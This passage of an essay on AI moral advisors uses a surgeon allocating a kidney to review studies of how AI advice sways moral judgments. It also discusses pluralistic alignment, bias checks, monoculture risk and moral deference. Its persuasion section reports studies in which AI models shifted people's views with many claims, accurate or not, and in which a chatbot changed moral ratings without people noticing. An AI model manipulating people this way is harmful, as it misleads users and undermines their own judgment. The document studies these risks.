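In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) showed people advice on whether to push a stranger off a bridge in a version of the trolley problem. They varied whether the advice favoured or opposed pushing, whether it included an argument, and whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or "a moral advisor". They analysed the answers of 1,269 people who correctly recalled the advice and its source.

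| Named source | Argument given | Thought pushing was right after advice to push | Thought pushing was right after advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Removing the argument made no significant difference, although people rated advice with an argument as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept advice to escape a hard dilemma and then persuade themselves that it was plausible. They point out that people who followed advice from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than people who followed identical advice from the moral advisor. The comparison covers only people who followed the advice, which weakens it. Those who follow a source they don't regard as a moral authority may be people who already found its advice plausible.

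The experiment had no group without advice, so it shows the gap between people given opposite recommendations, but not how far either recommendation moved them. The researchers chose this dilemma because earlier work had found an unusually strong effect on it.

A smaller experiment found that reasons do matter. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had people answer moral dilemmas aloud after hearing answers that went against common moral norms. The answers came from six actors on a video call or from a supposed AI, which was a set of recordings in a robotic voice. When the AI gave a sentence or two of justification, people conformed to it more, nearly as much as to the actors. Perhaps people need a reason before they accept an answer that seems wrong. But the study had only 165 participants, including a control group, so it is weaker evidence than the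 larger experiment.

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports four experiments at the University of Regensburg in which advice was about equally influential whether it was labelled as AI or human. In the last experiment, 358 people made their own choices before seeing any advice. Between about 5% and 35% of those who then got opposing advice switched, depending on the dilemma and the advice. In the bridge dilemma, 10 of the 31 people who had chosen to push switched after being advised not to, and 5 of the 103 who had refused switched after being advised to push.

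If supporting advice changes nobody's mind, these figures imply that about 27% of Wolff's participants would push if everyone were advised to, and about 16% if everyone were advised not to. This gap of 11 percentage points can be roughly compared with the gap of 43–59 points in Krügel and colleagues' earlier experiment. The participants and the wording also differed, so deciding first may not explain all of the difference. Still, the smaller gap is a good reason to have the surgeon record her choice before the advisor displays anything, as she does in the original example. However, people who have committed themselves may resist good advice as well as bad.

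Conversation can be more persuasive than a single message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, in which people discussed UK policies with human persuaders or with AI models instructed to persuade them. The AI changed people's agreement with a policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. It also raised average donations to a charity from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

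Persuasion correlated closely with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when claims were false. The effect on policy views shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. These experiments didn't test judgments about particular moral cases, but they suggest that a long list of reasons could mislead the surgeon more than a verdict alone. A better flag would give her one short reason she can check against the charts.

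There is some evidence of lasting effects on moral judgments too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that tried to lower their high ratings and raise their low ones. On a nine-point scale, the high ratings fell by about half a point and the low ones rose by more than a point, and both shifts were still there two weeks later. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway if they are partly noise, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that they say rule out this explanation. They also conclude that people didn't notice the influence, but their evidence is indirect, since they infer this from people rating the persuasive and neutral chatbots as similarly likeable and convincing.

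### Reporting several standards side by side

If the surgeon is likely to follow whichever verdict she sees, showing her only one hides the dispute from her. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for an AI system to represent conflicting values. *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers, such as the case for A and the case for B. *Steerable pluralism* means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as the hospital's policy. *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population does.

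Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues would include answers that have some inconclusive evidence behind them or that a substantial part of the population accepts. A popular prejudice could qualify unless designers add a restriction, which would need its own standard. Including weak answers can also create a false balance, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing how much support each answer has. Steerable pluralism requires someone to decide which perspectives to allow. Otherwise, the consistent racist will get an advisor that shares his outlook.

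Distributional pluralism is a poor fit for an advisor if designers apply it literally. If 55% of the public would choose A, the advisor would recommend A to 55% of surgeons and B to the rest. Two surgeons with the same patients could get opposite advice, and neither would learn that the public is divided. The advisor should report the percentages instead.

The advisor should also state which population its percentages describe. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows how a correct total can hide errors about the groups within it. Suppose 80% of dialysis patients and 20% of an equally large group of other people would choose A. A model that reverses these figures still gives the correct total of 50%, but the surgeon would read that most dialysis patients favour B.

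Even accurate percentages don't explain why people disagree. An advisor can help explain this by showing which weights lead to which decision, as Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggested for METHAD. They think this could promote "rational dissensus", in which people may go on disagreeing but can say what reasons divide them. They take the term from Wilkinson and Savulescu's 2018 article on the Charlie Gard case.

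For the surgeon, the disagreement can come down to whether A's seven extra years of waiting outweigh B's six extra years of life. They do if a year of waiting is worth more than about 0.86 of a year of life. An advisor could show where each standard falls relative to that threshold (the weights are invented).

| Standard | What a year of waiting is worth, in years of life | Patient favoured |
|---|---|---|
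| Surgeon's own weights, without postal code | 0.7 | B |
| Patients on the waiting list | 0.9 | A |
| General public | 1.0 | A |
| Transplant physicians | 0.4 | B |

Showing the weights is more useful than reporting a two–two tie, because the surgeon can see that her own weight is close to the dividing line and can ask the physicians why theirs are so low. This works only if the disagreement is about weights. The table can't represent the view that a kidney should always go to whoever has waited longest.

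### Running the checks in order

The surgeon may not have time to study a table at 3 a.m., so an advisor could instead run a series of checks, starting with the ones that make the fewest assumptions. Suppose a model of her choices gives a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained, 0.07 to each year of waiting and 0.49 to living in a richer postal code, and that A lives in the richer area.

| Check | Result | What the advisor can say |
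|---|---|---|
| Her own past judgments | The weights favour A by 0.38, so she would choose A about 59% of the time | "This is in line with your usual choices." |
| Excluded features | Without postal code, they favour B by 0.11, or about 53% to 47% | "Postal code may have tipped your choice." |
| Affected population | Patients and the public both favour A | "The people with a claim to set priorities would choose A." |
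| Expert reasons | A physician notices that A's forecast predates a heart attack, and A would now gain five years, not eight | "The forecast for A is out of date." |

None of the first three results shows who should get the kidney. Her choice of A is consistent, but it could be consistently biased. Removing postal code turns a slight preference for A into a slight preference for B, which is a reason to flag the possible bias but hardly enough to conclude that B should get the kidney. The population's view gives her a reason to choose A even if she disagrees, but it doesn't establish that A is the right choice.

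The physician's discovery means that B would gain nine more years than A, so every standard in the earlier table now favours B. The surgeon's own weights, with the postal code included, still favour A by 0.08. The advisor can now tell her that only the postal code supports her choice.

In this case the last check should have come first, because the other three all used the old forecast. An advisor should probably separate experts' facts from their moral arguments and check the facts before anything else. Checking the surgeon's own judgments before the list of excluded features is also questionable, since a consistentravist passes the first check and rejects the list used in the second. Consulting the population before the experts makes sense for setting priorities, where the public has a right to a say, but less sense if the advisor is looking for evidence of what is right.

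The order of the checks matters most if the advisor stops at the first problem it finds. It could instead run every check and show the surgeon only the best-supported result, but more checks bring more false alarms. If each of four independent checks wrongly flags 10% of correct choices, about 34% of correct choices will get at least one false alarm.

### When millions of people use the same standard

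A mistake in the advisor's standard affects everyone who follows it. Surgeons who used to make different mistakes start to make the same ones, and comparing their judgments can't reveal this shared bias because they agree.

An advisor can make a group's majority less accurate even if it improves each member's judgment. Suppose 11 surgeons judge independently and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 92% of the time. If they all adopt the verdicts of an advisor that is right 80% of the time, each surgeon improves, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. A hospital also learns nothing new from a second opinion if both surgeons adopt the same advisor's verdicts.

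Patients also lose a safeguard when hospitals all follow the same advisor. If three hospitals each have a 10% chance of wrongly turning a patient away, and they judge independently, the chance that all three do so is one in a thousand. If they all follow one advisor with the same error rate, the chance is one in ten. Sorensen and colleagues call this kind of uniformity algorithmic monoculture and mention it as a source of unfairness.

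Such a bias can also distort the evidence people would use to find it. If surgeons learn from the advisor to penalise past drinking, a later survey of surgeons will seem to confirm the penalty. Collecting some judgments from people who haven't used the advisor would reduce this risk. One advantage of a common standard is that once someone finds the mistake, a single update can correct the advice everywhere, which is much easier than retraining thousands of surgeons who each have their own biases.

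### Who should choose the standard

The user has the best claim to choose the standard for decisions about her own life, but the surgeon is allocating a public resource. The hospital, or the body that runs the waiting list, can set priorities for everyone, publish them, hear objections, and then direct the advisor to follow that policy.

The hospital would have to check that the advisor really follows the policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that, in one area of decision-making, models were similarly accurate even though they differed greatly in how well their decision process matched the organisation's. Two advisors could both choose B in most test cases, one because B would live longer and the other because B lives in a richer area. Swap tests would help the hospital tell them apart.

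Developers make many of these choices by default when they train a model. They know the system best, but surgeons and patients didn't choose them and may not know what they decided. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to them. A developer could reduce this concern by publishing the standard and letting institutions change it within limits.

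Some of those limits belong in law. A rule against racial discrimination protects patients even if the surgeon, the hospital and most local people would like to ignore it. But laws can be unjust, and legislators can't specify how many years of life should count as much as nine years of waiting. For kidneys, it seems best for the law to set the most important exclusions, a public body to set the priorities, and the surgeon to decide whatever the law and that body leave open. The developer should then carry out these choices and disclose any it makes because nobody else has.

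### Skill, responsibility and deference

A surgeon who consults an advisor every night may get worse at judging without it. Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability*, a 2022 essay by the ethicist Nikolaj Møller, holds that people learn morality largely by acting and seeing what follows. If so, a surgeon who accepts the advisor's verdicts loses practice, while one who decides first and then answers a question from it may gain some. None of the experiments above measured either effect. A hospital could do so by switching the advisor off on randomly chosen nights and testing whether its surgeons still judge as well as they did before they began using it.

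Advice may also make people feel less responsible for their decisions. In Wolff's first experiment, with 1,168 people, those who got advice felt less responsible in the less severe dilemmas. The surgeon remains responsible whatever she feels, and a hospital can make this clear by requiring her to record her own reason for each choice. "The advisor recommended B" shouldn't count as one. As Demaree-Cotton and colleagues point out, an AI can't take part in justifying a decision to a patient as a person can, so someone has to be able to explain to patient A why B got the kidney.

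The objection from moral deference is that there is something wrong with taking moral advice on trust, even if it is correct. People rarely object to trusting a financial advisor's arithmetic, but it seems odd to believe that an act is wrong only because an app says so. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives an argument of this kind in a 2021 paper, which Møller summarises roughly as follows:

1. We should follow someone's moral advice only if that person has moral authority.
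2. To establish moral authority, we have to find the person wise, compassionate and trustworthy.
3. To judge this, we need body language, facial expressions and tone of voice.
4. AI systems have none of these, so we shouldn't follow their moral advice.

Møller answers the third premise by noting that readers judge authors wise from their books alone, and that a fully paralysed veteran could still give wise advice. He answers the second by saying that a trusted friend can vouch for someone we have never met. He answers the first with the example of Henry, a shy man who lacks authority in his community but is an excellent judge of Christian morality. People who know that he judges well have reason to follow his advice. Møller concludes that what matters is whether an advisor is a better judge than we are.

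The reply to the third premise seems right. AI systems can now speak in expressive voices, and hardly anyone would say that this gives them moral authority. Sparrow's better point is that a person with authority can stand behind their words. Unlike the advisor, a colleague who urges the surgeon to choose B can be ashamed if the advice was careless. This is a reason for a person to take responsibility for the decision, but it doesn't show that the advisor's evidence about the surgeon's bias is worthless.

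Henry is a less convincing example. He knows what Christian morality requires, so he can help people who already accept that standard, but his example doesn't show that anyone should defer to another person about which standard to accept. Møller's test also faces the credentials problem. He proposes two credentials, relevant moral experience and freedom from distorting influences. An AI has no experience of life on dialysis, but researchers can test whether postal codes affect its answers. It could therefore be better able than the surgeon to notice that kind of bias, without being a better judge of who should get the kidney.

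The more a user has to trust an advisor, the more the advisor has to prove. In UAB's account, May distinguishes moral performance, producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A surgeon who follows an unexplained verdict relies on the system's competence, which good past answers don't establish. If the advisor shows her that she picked the patient from the richer area in 124 of 200 pairs of otherwise identical patients, she needs to trust only the count. She can decide for herself whether it gives her a reason to choose differently.
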